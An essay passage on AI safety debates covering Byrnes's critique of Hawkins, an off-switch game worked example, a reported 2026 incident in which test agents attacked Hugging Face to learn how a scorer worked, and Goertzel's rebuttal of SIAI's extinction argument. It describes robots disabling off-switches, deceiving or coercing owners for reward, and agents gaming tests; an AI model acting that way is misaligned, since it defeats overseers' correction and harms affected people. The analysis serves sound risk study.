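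Byrnes offers Hawkins himself as an example. In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins describes how the neocortex can thwart the old brain and presents this as a very good thing. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins recommends this yet sees no way for a machine to thwart the drives its makers install.

This is a fair criticism of Hawkins's consistency, but it is weaker as evidence about machines. Byrnes believes that every human desire ultimately comes from inborn drives, including the desire to overrule an appetite. On his account, when someone resists cake because they want to be admired, one inborn drive is overriding another, and the neocortex is not overriding the drives themselves. Still, a designer who knew every drive could not easily have predicted which one would prevail.

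Byrnes would also add the safeguards that Hawkins expects engineers to build in. He considers a module that would stop a machine from copying its own code. The module would have to be simple, for the same reason as the Judge. If a machine far more intelligent than the module had a reason to copy itself, it would look for a way round the module. Byrnes concludes that such safeguards would help most while the machine was still learning, and that later they would work reliably only if the machine's own goals gave it a reason to keep them in place.

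### The off-switch with numbers

An invented example shows how much a machine's behaviour depends on its goal. Two robots on Mars are each about to level a patch of ground, and nearby engineers can switch either one off. Both robots have the same accurate map of the world and predict a 40 per cent chance that the engineers will stop the work if they can.

The first robot has one fixed goal, which scores 10 points if it finishes levelling the ground and 0 otherwise. The second robot aims to do whatever is good for the engineers but is unsure what that is. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that levelling the ground is worth 10 points to them, and a 40 per cent chance that it would destroy something they need, which scores minus 10. It expects the engineers to know which is true and to stop it only if the work would do harm.

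| Choice | Score for the robot with a fixed goal | Score for the robot that is unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch and do the work | 10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Leave the switch alone and let the engineers decide | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The two robots have identical maps, but the first gains 4 points by disabling the switch and the second loses 4. They choose differently because the first treats a decision to stop the work as an obstacle, as Russell's coffee robot did, while the second learns from it that the work would have been a mistake.

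Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a general version of this result in *The Off-Switch Game*. They wanted to test informal arguments about shutdown, including the claim that a machine would resist it only if somebody programmed it to preserve itself. They showed that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot that aims at the human's benefit never does worse by waiting for permission, and does strictly better whenever it thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. But a robot that is certain of its goal has a reason to wait only if it believes the human will never err. Uncertainty also gives a robot no reason to wait if it treats being switched off as a random event rather than as information from the human's decision.

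Real people make mistakes, which weakens the result. Suppose the engineers are equally likely to choose wrongly whether the work is good or bad, with probability *e*. Waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* to the second robot, and acting at once is still worth 2, so it waits as long as *e* is below 0.4. If it becomes 95 per cent sure that the work is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*. It now disables the switch unless the engineers are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. With these payoffs, the robot defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is.

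A robot should sometimes not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch. But people most need to stop a robot when it is confident and mistaken, and its confidence removes its reason to let them. The exact conditions under which a robot would let people switch it off also depend on assumptions about human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) replaced the original assumptions, which it described as typically unrealistic, and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

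The second robot accepts being stopped because it has an unusual goal. Somebody would have to design that goal and get it into the Judge, which has no concept of engineers or what they want.

### Replies on Numenta's forum

Byrnes invited comments on Numenta's forum, in a thread called *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. One member summed up his worry as "Fear, Uncertainty, Doubt", but several others took the problem seriously and suggested solutions.

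One idea was that a proper Judge would learn from experience alongside the artificial neocortex. If the owner could reward and punish the robot, it would learn that ignoring the owner led to bad experiences. Byrnes imagined a remote control with "good" and "bad" buttons, and pointed out that the robot could learn to value any of three things. If it valued the owner's approval, it might deceive the owner when it expected to get away with it. If it valued the owner pressing the button, it might force the owner to press it. If it valued only the button being pressed, it might kill the owner and press the button itself. All three robots could behave well in training, as long as the owner kept hold of the remote. Byrnes thought the idea was promising only if researchers first made a breakthrough in identifying what a machine has learned to value.

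Another proposal was to give the machine many goals and many signals of success, as animals have. The company machine could gain points for a higher share price and lose them for lawsuits. This would probably be an improvement, because several measures are harder to cheat than one, but a clever machine could still avoid lawsuits by hiding what it had done.

Someone in the thread also raised the possibility that other AGIs, run by the FBI or the defence department, would stop one that went wrong. Byrnes asked in reply what code an FBI programmer would write to make the agency's machine follow orders in both letter and spirit. Other AGIs might limit the damage from a single failure, but they would not help if nobody knew how to give any of them the right goals.

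One member accepted that a robot should be rewarded for pleasing its owner rather than for making coffee, so that it would gain nothing by continuing to make coffee the owner no longer wanted. Byrnes agreed that "Do whatever my owner wants me to do" would be a good goal, perhaps even a safe one. He said a good method for giving a robot that goal would be a giant leap forward.

Another respondent questioned Hawkins's plan to leave out the old brain. He noted that people with damage to the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, have very poor judgement. He found it hard to imagine a useful intelligence developing empathy, or values that people would be comfortable with, unless it had the same basic drives as humans.

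### A model that only answers questions

A more modest proposal in the thread supports Hawkins's view better. It describes a slice of artificial cortex that receives a question, such as whether it will rain next month, and returns a prediction. It would have no reward and no Judge, because the person asking would supply all the motivation. Such a system would be close to the map with no goals that Hawkins describes and would have no reason to resist being switched off.

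Byrnes had been enthusiastic about this idea a couple of years earlier. He came to doubt that such a system could become very capable, because he thinks reward helps people think as well as act. In his view, small pieces of the brain's model compete for influence, which they gain by predicting correctly and by leading to reward. A system without reward can select pieces only by their accuracy, which doesn't work for predictions that make themselves true. "I will move my arm" is always correct if the prediction itself moves the arm, so its accuracy doesn't show whether moving the arm was a good idea.

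The same problem applies to habits of thought. Someone who expects to break a hard problem into parts, and then does so, has predicted correctly whether or not the method helps. Byrnes thought a system would need reward to learn which methods are worth using. Without reward, he expected it to do well on questions it can answer without deliberation, and poorly on those where it must plan its work and give up on dead ends. He held this view tentatively and did not want to discourage others from trying.

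Another forum member doubted that the idea made sense, because an answer is itself an action and something must drive the system to choose it. That objection seems too strong, since a fixed instruction to report the most probable answer would be enough. Byrnes's doubt about harder questions is more serious, and language models provide a partial test of it. Training them to predict text was enough to produce good answers on a wide range of subjects. Developers then added reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, partly to improve the models' work on long problems, as one would expect from Byrnes's argument.

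Byrnes also doubts that people would be satisfied with a machine that only answers questions. In the *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he argues that an AGI with no preferences about the future would get little done, and that a less cautious company would soon overtake its makers. He does not conclude that every capable machine must seek power, because in his view instrumental convergence comes mainly from preferences about how the world will be weeks or months ahead. Humans combine such preferences with others and have still built science and a world economy. Byrnes thinks a brain-like machine might combine them too, but that somebody has to work out how. Hawkins cannot rely on a question-answering machine in any case, because he wants robots that will build things on Mars.

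### Goal states in the Thousand Brains Project

The project that Hawkins now advises has already built some of the machinery for goals. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the project's first working system, Monty. Monty consists of learning modules, each modelled on a cortical column. A module can recognise objects and also send out a goal state, which specifies, for example, where a sensor or an object should be. A separate motor system, which has no information about objects, turns the goal state into movements.

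So far, Monty's goals are about gathering information. Suppose a module calculates that the object it is sensing is probably a mug but might be a can of soup. It overlays its models of the two, finds the point where they differ most, on the handle, and sends out the goal of moving the sensor there. The tests have mostly involved recognising household objects in a simulation where nothing moves when the sensor touches it, so a misaligned goal could do no harm.

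The team plans to have modules pass goal states to one another and split large tasks into smaller ones. Their example starts with "an innate requirement", such as a person's wish for more energy. A module that models alertness sets the goal of making coffee and passes it to a module that models the kitchen, which calls on one that models the coffee machine. Clay and colleagues want future systems to change the world as well as understand it, and say that later versions will certainly use reinforcement learning.

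Unlike Byrnes's Judge, this plan would not need a separate part to store values for patterns it did not understand, because the modules would work out each intermediate goal from their models of the world. That might remove one source of inner misalignment, which may help Hawkins. But reinforcement learning could bring it back, and the team also expects actions that first required planning to become automatic with enough repetition. The plan does not solve outer misalignment, because everything in the coffee example follows from the innate requirement. Clay and colleagues do not explain how engineers would write such a requirement for a machine, or how the machine would detect that it had met it.

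Their paper does not discuss safety. The chapter headings that the Thousand Brains Project published for Hawkins's December 2025 talk on its plans cover expanding the community, building a platform and adding capabilities, but not safety. This is weak evidence about the project's priorities, since the talk lasted about six minutes and a system that recognises objects such as mugs is not dangerous. But the team intends to build systems that pursue goals in the world, and would need an answer to Byrnes before those systems became capable.

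Hawkins's claim that goals are an optional extra is therefore only partly true of his own design. The top-level requirement has to come from outside the learning modules, as he says, but the ability to set goals is part of every module. Engineers who added a badly chosen requirement would connect it to a system already built to find ways of meeting it.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 bears on Hawkins's claim that a machine will have unwanted aims only if somebody designs them in. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are language models that can act on a computer, when hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to do this. The evaluation organisation METR sent investigators to OpenAI, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack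 to a search for ways to cheat the test. A mistake had made the tasks of many agents impossible, and these agents looked for other ways to get a passing score. They joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task, and METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The attack therefore looks like a means to a goal that people had set, which is what Omohundro's argument predicts. It does not settle the matter for cortical machines, because a language model learns from human text and has no separate Judge. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents in training, but according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused such behaviour. If they did, engineers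 created the unwanted aim by accident, which is the kind of mistake Byrnes expects from people who choose rewards for a cortical machine.

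## Ben Goertzel's 2010 rebuttal of the argument that AGI would probably end humanity

Ben Goertzel accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity but disputed that it probably would. He gave his reasons in a blog post on 29 October 2010, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET also published. He could not offer Hawkins's reassurance, which depends on leaving the old brain's drives out of the machine, because he wanted to build a machine that chose its actions according to explicit goals.

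### A dispute with former partners

Goertzel had been SIAI's Director of Research while it helped to fund OpenCog. The partnership faded after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as head of SIAI, which later decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, an interview published on the science news site Phys.org in June 2011, still listed him as an adviser.

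Goertzel wrote the essay because of the reaction to an earlier post about his AGI project. Commenters influenced by SIAI told him that creating AGI without a proof of its friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared it to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection with SIAI, but others sent him similar messages privately.

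OpenCog was Goertzel's attempt at integrative AGI. One component automatically learned small programs, favouring simple ones, and another, called Probabilistic Logic Networks, reasoned about uncertain facts. In January 2012 he estimated that his team had implemented about half of the design. He expected that the finished system would at first resemble a child with very uneven abilities, and thought that teaching it would matter as much as programming it.

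### What the "Scary Idea" claims

Goertzel defined SIAI's "Scary Idea" as the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He complained that people rarely explained what "provably" meant. He suggested it meant that mathematical arguments implied the machine was safe, given assumptions that some responsible group found reasonable. The word "involuntary" mattered to him because he hoped to become something more than human himself. He wanted others to have the same choice, and the human race to continue for those who preferred it.

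The argument that he assembled for this claim has four premises, which he had often heard from people around SIAI:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon lose respect for them.
- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
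- A hard takeoff that starts from a design without a proof of friendliness is highly likely to produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises. He found the premise about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the other three.

Readers discussed the essay on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality. One found it odd that Goertzel had needed to construct the argument, since his version matched what forum members had been saying all along. But when another commenter asked for a single link to a well-organised statement of it, people suggested a 44-page paper and a collection of posts.

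Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, gave the most detailed response in a written exchange with Goertzel that ran from January to May 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he conceded that many people at SIAI held the Scary Idea but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He pointed to a paper he had written with Anna Salamon, which claimed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel called this claim almost obvious. In his experience, SIAI's supporters said in conversation that destruction was nearly certain, but when he challenged them, they said only that the risk was above zero.

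### Random minds and engineered ones

Goertzel was unsure whether even a random mind would be dangerous to humans. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe, which would make a machine reluctant to crush other thinking beings, but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

On LessWrong, one commenter defended a bolder version of this idea, arguing that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have empathy because a machine without it would give up the benefits of very long-term cooperation with people for a small immediate gain. Another commenter cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is better than their trading partner at everything can still gain from trade, because nobody can do everything at once.

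Others pointed out that this principle assumes low transaction costs. A machine might lose more by waiting for slow human replies than it gained from the help. The principle also assumes that neither side can turn the other into something more useful. A company cannot do this to its suppliers, but a powerful machine might be able to do it to human bodies. It would then compare the benefits of trading with people to the benefits of replacing them.

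Goertzel's better objection was that nobody plans to pick a mind at random. In 2010 Salamon gave a guest lecture in a course Goertzel taught with his father at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, and she supported this with the point about random minds. Goertzel answered that he wanted to build a machine with a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly humanlike way of thinking, then raise it with care and bring it into society. He said he had had much the same argument with several other people from SIAI, including Yudkowsky.

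His objection succeeds against the argument as he reports it. Almost no random arrangement of metal can fly, but that is no guide to how safe a new aircraft is, because engineers choose from a tiny, unusual subset of arrangements. The aircraft's safety depends on how accurately they can choose a design that works. Aircraft engineers learned to do this partly by studying crashes, but according to the risk argument, the makers of AGI may not survive their first accident.

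A LessWrong commenter made a version of the argument that does not depend on random minds. Complex programs nearly always have faults in the parts that nobody has specifically tested, so a self-improving AGI is likely to have faults in whatever is supposed to stop it killing people. When someone asked whether the machine could repair its own faults, the reply was that it would not try to repair a fault in its goals. The argument is a good reason to expect trouble, but it does not give a probability of extinction, and most software faults are minor.

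A commenter on the dialogue attributed the disagreement to different ideas of what an AGI would be. People on LessWrong tended to imagine a computer program, whereas those who thought like Goertzel imagined something at least partly like a person. People who imagine a program expect it to follow a badly written goal to the letter, while those who imagine a child expect it to learn what its parents meant. Neither idea is evidence about how a particular design would behave, and OpenCog was too incomplete in 2010 to provide any.

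### Whether human values are fragile

Goertzel considered human values fairly robust rather than fragile. They have changed throughout history and already take many forms, and he expected them to keep changing along with AGI.

Goertzel's evidence does not bear directly on Yudkowsky's claim. The values of ancient Rome and modern Sweden differ greatly, but both are societies of people who get bored, love their children and enjoy company. Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that lacked one of these traits altogether, and history has no examples of a society like that. Human values vary safely, but that does not show that a machine with values just outside the human range would be safe.

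One LessWrong commenter argued that the main danger was the difficulty of building roughly human values into a machine, which most AGI programmers underestimate. The commenter thought Goertzel had focused instead on a lesser problem, that such values might quickly deteriorate once a machine had them. Later in the essay, Goertzel wrote that human values are nebulous, fuzzy and always shifting, and that people understand them mostly through habit, empathy and experience. He used this to argue that nobody could define friendliness precisely enough for a proof, but it is also a reason to expect mistakes from anyone who tries to give a machine those values without one.

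Another commenter thought nobody had shown that the core of friendliness is complex. A very short formula produces the endlessly intricate shape of the Mandelbrot set, and a few simple principles might similarly produce complicated moral judgements. If so, this would help Goertzel's case a lot. However, philosophers have looked for such principles for centuries without agreeing on them, so a programmer could not simply look them up.

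### Gradual takeoff, in 2010 and in 2026

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not think he could estimate its odds with much confidence. He considered one very unlikely until an AGI had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. If he was right, people would be able to study weaker systems before they had to deal with a dangerous one.

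Guesses on LessWrong about the speed of takeoff varied widely. One commenter imagined millions of copies of Yudkowsky's mind, each running a thousand times faster than the original. The copies would change their own code and keep the versions that scored best on intelligence tests. The commenter thought this could bring about a singularity in a week. Someone replied that the scenario was laughably overoptimistic. In another comment, a user predicted that software improvements would be large at first and then slow down, and that growth would become exponential only if the machine could also keep adding hardware.

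Sixteen years later, in August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that leading figures in the AI industry believe machines are starting to accelerate their own evolution. If they are right, Axios wrote, the world may be in the opening stages of an intelligence explosion. These people know the technology well, but they also sell it. AI can speed up AI research without starting a self-sustaining loop, so their belief is weak evidence of a takeoff.

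Progress up to 2026 fits Goertzel's forecast better than it fits a sudden leap by an obscure machine, because the public watched language models improve over years of releases. But he also expected an unmistakable sign before the dangerous stage, and the signs so far have been less clear. Experts still disagree about whether the best systems have general intelligence, so the dangerous stage could begin before people agree that it has.

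In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, which is the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. He also shows that this is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that every generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and designs the next one. If each generation takes a year, capability grows about a thousandfold in ten years, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now suppose that each generation takes half as long as the one before:

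1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years

An unlimited number of generations would fit into two years, and capability would have no upper limit. But real generations take time because they include work such as running experiments and making chips. If each generation takes at least a month, at most twelve can happen in a year, and growth towards infinity is impossible.

This gives Goertzel only limited support, because twelve doublings in a year would still make the AI 4,096 times as capable. Ord also identifies a type of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. People could lose control long before growth became infinite. His analysis suggests that if a self-sustaining loop had started, the time between generations should keep shrinking because AI was doing more of the work. That would be much better evidence of a loop than an announcement.

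A slow takeoff also helps only if people use the extra time well. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, long believed that takeoff would be relatively gradual and that people would make AI safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). His forecast could be wrong, but it can't be dismissed as the view of someone who always expected a sudden disaster.

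### Whether a machine would keep its goals

Goertzel had no strong view on how a hard takeoff would end if it started from a machine that seemed friendly but had not been proven friendly. He thought the odds would depend on features of the machine that researchers would discover by experimenting with early AGIs. He and Muehlhauser disagreed about one very important feature, whether the machine would keep its goals as it rewrote itself.

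Their example was a superhuman machine whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser, citing Omohundro, thought the machine was unlikely to change this goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already had.

Goertzel suspected that such a machine could not exist. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power, so he expected any real mind to rely partly on unconscious processes that interact with its surroundings. These processes might make it drift from some goals towards others. He thought it would drift away from stupid goals like this one, which he described as out of sync with the cosmos. Muehlhauser could not see what "stupid" meant here, since the goal would not be stupid by the machine's own standards. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument, but said that SIAI had none either.

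Goertzel made his objection more precise in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). He granted that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis might be true in principle, but asked why anyone should care what is possible in principle. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and final goals are closely related in practice, so minds at a given level of intelligence are much more likely to have some goals than others. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats orthogonality as a forecast. But Goertzel had no evidence that the likely goals are good for people, which his rebuttal also requires.

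Goertzel's own example did not help his argument. Bostrom had written that a superintelligence that cared only about calculating the digits of pi was possible, and probably easier to build than one that cared about human welfare. Goertzel replied that this calculation does not require superintelligence, so the machine would very likely end up with some less idiotic goal. One reader answered that intelligent people already devote their lives to pi, searching its digits for patterns, inventing faster ways to compute it and building special computers to do so. Those people have other interests too, but they show that a simple goal can occupy an intelligent mind indefinitely.

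Goertzel also rejected instrumental convergence. He agreed that aims such as gaining resources would help with a wide range of goals, but denied that many machines would therefore adopt them. He thought this step depended on something like natural selection among separate AIs competing for resources, and he doubted the future would look like that. Muehlhauser correctly replied that the argument requires only a machine that makes plans, whether or not it has rivals. Goertzel had a better point about the phrase "a wide range", which is too vague to show that any particular machine would behave this way.

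Goertzel's belief in drifting goals is also less comforting than he made it sound. Drift can remove mistakes that fixed goals would make permanent, but it can just as easily remove good goals, including whatever kindness a machine's makers have taught it. People would be safe only if goals tended to drift towards ones they would welcome, and Goertzel offered an intuition to support this. Goertzel (2008) set out a formal way of thinking about goal drift and warned that the mathematics proved nothing. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, still held that the problem of goal drift has no full solution that is both general and realistic.

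### GOLEM and the limits of proof

SIAI wanted developers to wait for a provably safe design, but Goertzel doubted that one was feasible. He argued that a proof would apply to an abstract mathematical computer, and that extending it to a real one would depend on current physics, which scientists sometimes revise drastically. He also argued that no proof could rule out every surprise. As a deliberately silly example, he imagined aliens waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before swooping down to eat everyone.

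Even a perfect proof would show only that a machine would pursue some precisely stated goal. Somebody would still have to define "safety" or "friendliness" that precisely, and Goertzel did not think anyone knew how. Yudkowsky had suggested having a machine work out what humanity would want if people were better informed and had thought for longer, which Goertzel dismissed as excellent science fiction.

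Goertzel had his own design, GOLEM (Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture), which he thought came closer to provable friendliness than anything SIAI had made public. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes an outer structure that engineers could wrap around many different AGI systems. The structure includes a powerful but narrow AI that estimates probabilities. He argued informally that a machine built this way might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. He wanted it to be probably beneficial and "almost surely not destructive".

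GOLEM would need far too much computing power for anyone to build it in the near future. Goertzel took this as a sign of a general problem, and strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system that could run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable, so that nobody could prove in advance what it would do. Even if computers became powerful enough to run GOLEM, people would still have to choose its initial goals, and its structure would preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

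Some of his critics on LessWrong agreed with him about proof. One thought a complete proof was out of reach, because nobody had ever managed one for anything nearly so complex and it would be as likely to contain errors as the program itself. This commenter still wanted developers to move in that direction, saw many options between waiting for a proof and hoping for the best, and objected that AI researchers were publishing everything and taking no precautions. Another argued that too little rigour guarantees disaster, but that too much lets a less careful project finish first.

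These comments point to a gap in Goertzel's case. If nobody can prove that a machine is safe, waiting for a proof is pointless, but the machine is still as dangerous as before. A developer could still test each version, limit what it can access and keep dangerous details private. Goertzel did want developers to study early systems before building stronger ones, but he disagreed with people who thought even the early systems were too dangerous to build.

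### From "not shown to be likely" to "go ahead"

Goertzel's main complaint was that SIAI had shown only that something frightening was possible, which is very different from showing that it is likely. He was right, but a risk can be unlikely and still be too large to accept. Suppose that somebody builds AGI without a proof of safety, and consider three made-up probabilities:

- a 30 per cent chance of a hard takeoff;
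- if that happens, a 40 per cent chance that the machine's goals differ seriously from what people want;
- if both happen, a 50 per cent chance that the result is the end of humanity.

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

Someone who held these three modest estimates would reject the Scary Idea but still think the project had a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone. The Scary Idea requires much more confidence, because the three probabilities would have to average about 97 per cent to make extinction 90 per cent likely. They would have to average less than 10 per cent to bring the risk below one in a thousand, and Goertzel's essay gives no grounds for estimates that low. This calculation omits misuse and any disaster that happens without a hard takeoff.

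Goertzel could accept all this and still say that delaying AGI would be worse. Many people die every day, and he thought advanced AGI would help cure diseases and greatly extend life. He joked that anyone who held back a beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was killing his grandmother. He also thought AGI might protect people from other dangerous technologies, such as engineered pathogens, which he doubted humans could manage without help.

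A LessWrong commenter put deaths worldwide at 150,000 a day, or about 55 million a year. If AGI prevented all of them from the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favourable to Goertzel, a one-year delay would lead to 55 million deaths. The world had about 7 billion people in 2010, so a 0.8 per cent chance of extinction would cause as many deaths on average. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction from 6 per cent to 5. Counting future generations would make the case for delay much stronger, while counting the other dangers that AGI might prevent would make it weaker.

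The main question is whether a year's delay would reduce the risk at all. Goertzel thought that people would learn about AGI's ethics mainly by building and studying early versions, so a year spent only on theory might teach them very little. He also thought that humanity would never voluntarily stop technological progress. If careful developers paused and careless ones carried on, the delay could make things worse. These are serious arguments against a pause by one company, but weaker ones against rules that apply to everyone.

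Another LessWrong commenter warned against treating uncertainty itself as a reason for caution. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that when people are unsure even of their models of climate change, the expected cost of a catastrophe can become infinite. His critic Jim Manzi replied that, by this reasoning, someone who knew nothing should spend everything on the most mysterious danger they could think of. The commenter concluded that people should apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to AGI. That is sensible, but it requires an estimate of the risk, which Goertzel did not give.

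By the end of the dialogue, Goertzel thought that both sides had strong intuitions and weak arguments. He felt strongly that OpenCog could reach human-level intelligence and that it would be benevolent if people raised it properly, but he could defend only the claim that this was plausible. He observed that in a democratic society a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, whereas stopping someone else's takes an ironclad argument or a great deal of hysteria. This is true of most projects but not of new medicines, which companies must show to be safe before selling them, because other people bear the harm if the companies are wrong.

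Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would give up his work if someone gave him a rational argument that it would most probably be destructive to humanity. This is a very high standard, because a sound argument that the risk was 6 per cent, or even 40 per cent, would not have met it.

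## Goertzel's alternative: teaching, open development and decentralised control

Goertzel proposed using experiments to find out whether an AGI is safe if nobody can prove it. In the 2010 essay that IEET republished, he wanted researchers to start with systems of limited ability, such as artificial toddlers, video-game characters, robot butlers and helpers for scientists. They would study these systems' thinking and ethics and develop a theory of both. Humanity would then use the theory to choose its next step together, which might be to go ahead with a machine capable of a hard takeoff, pause because of the risks, or build a limited guardian, which he called an AGI Nanny.

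This plan works only if early systems resemble later ones in relevant ways. A robot toddler that shares its toys has never had a chance to take over anything, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a machine that could take over would behave. The plan also needs somebody who can enforce humanity's choice. Goertzel listed a pause as an option, but wrote in the same essay that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress.

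Goertzel gave his reasons in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), a paper he wrote with Joel Pitt, a colleague at Novamente. They argued that a ban was unlikely at any stage. Until some achievement made human-level AGI look obviously close, no government would want to restrict search engines or trading software, and nobody could say exactly which programs counted as steps towards AGI. After such an achievement, any country that ignored the ban would gain a large advantage, and its work would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. If a ban failed, people who cared less about ethics might build the first AGI.

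Much of this applies only to a ban on AI in general. Developers now train the most advanced models in huge data centres, which are hard to hide, so governments could limit the largest training runs without restricting AI characters in video games. But an approach to AGI that needed much less computing power would escape such a limit.

### Teaching a machine to behave well

Goertzel and Pitt proposed nine measures that they thought would improve the odds of friendly AGI, but said that none of them guaranteed it. They wanted AGI systems that were "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". A machine with a 75 per cent chance of being friendly would arguably meet that standard, but few people would accept the remaining 25 per cent risk.

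Several of the measures resemble raising a child. When people make moral judgements, they draw on different kinds of memory to compare a new situation with earlier ones, reason from principles they have learned, and act from habit. Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to have all these abilities, so that its ethics did not depend on only one. A human teacher would join the machine in a game world, reward or reproach its choices, and explain why. The machine would learn to share with its peers before it was taught about justice in the abstract.

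A machine could understand ethics perfectly and still not care about it, like a con artist who understands other people's moral feelings. Goertzel and Pitt planned to start OpenCog with a bias towards seeking its teacher's approval. That bias could lead to the deception that Byrnes feared from robots trained by remote control.

Goertzel and Pitt traced human empathy partly to touch in infancy and to the way people synchronise their breathing with others. OpenCog, acting through a game character, would have neither. They concluded that copying human motivation would be unwise, both for this reason and because people often abuse power. They preferred to give the machine a few explicit top goals, from which it would work out smaller ones, but admitted that other processes in the system might still make it act against those goals.

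The experiments had not yet tested much of this. OpenCog's game characters had goals such as keeping up their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company, but the team had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness.

Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the first stages of self-improvement to be slow, with the machine consulting people and other AGIs about changes to itself. This is almost the opposite of "boxing", in which developers keep a dangerous system isolated. The machine would need a strong built-in motivation to consult others, so its developers would have to solve part of the problem of giving it the right goals before the safeguard could help. A rival that skipped this consultation would also improve faster.

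Their ninth measure was to develop AGI sooner rather than later. Computers and programming tools keep improving, so the same ideas about AGI would lead to slower progress in 2012 than in 2022. An early start would give researchers time to work out the ethics while progress was still slow. This is a reasonable argument as long as early work does not attract the money and talent that speed up progress. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt saw no danger that practical work would outpace ethical theory, but their argument weakens over time because faster hardware makes an early start less and less possible.

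### Whose values the machine would learn

Someone has to decide what to teach a machine, however good the teaching is. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, then act on the wishes that converged. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. A wiser Fred would be horrified, so Yudkowsky did not count the murder as part of what Fred truly wants.

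Goertzel rewrote the example in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010). In his version, Fred wants to marry Susie because she unconsciously reminds him of his mother, and a wiser Fred would be disgusted by this. The same method would overrule his wish to marry her. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any machine that told him what he really wanted and then imposed it on him. He also doubted that there was a single wiser Fred, since Fred could develop in many directions depending on what happened to him.

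His alternative starts with the goals and beliefs that people have now. It treats them together, because what a goal means often depends on what a person believes. A computer would search for one set of goals and beliefs that did well on four criteria:

- it is logically consistent;
- it is compact, meaning that a short description can express it;
- it is close, on average, to the sets that people actually hold;
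- the evidence supports its beliefs.

Goertzel had some practical experience that favoured staying close to people's existing views. When he used OpenCog's reasoning component to repair inconsistent beliefs one at a time, the resulting beliefs were sometimes very different from the original ones, even though a consistent set existed that was similar to the originals. He acknowledged that this was not quite what Yudkowsky proposed.

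The search depends heavily on settings that somebody must choose, including the kind of average. Suppose that one candidate set is at a distance of 1 from the views of 90 per cent of people and 9 from the views of the rest. Another is at a distance of 2 from everyone. The ordinary average distance for the first set is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8

That beats 2, so the computer chooses the set that suits the majority. But if it squares the distances before averaging and then takes the square root, large disagreements count for more:

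√(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9²) = 3

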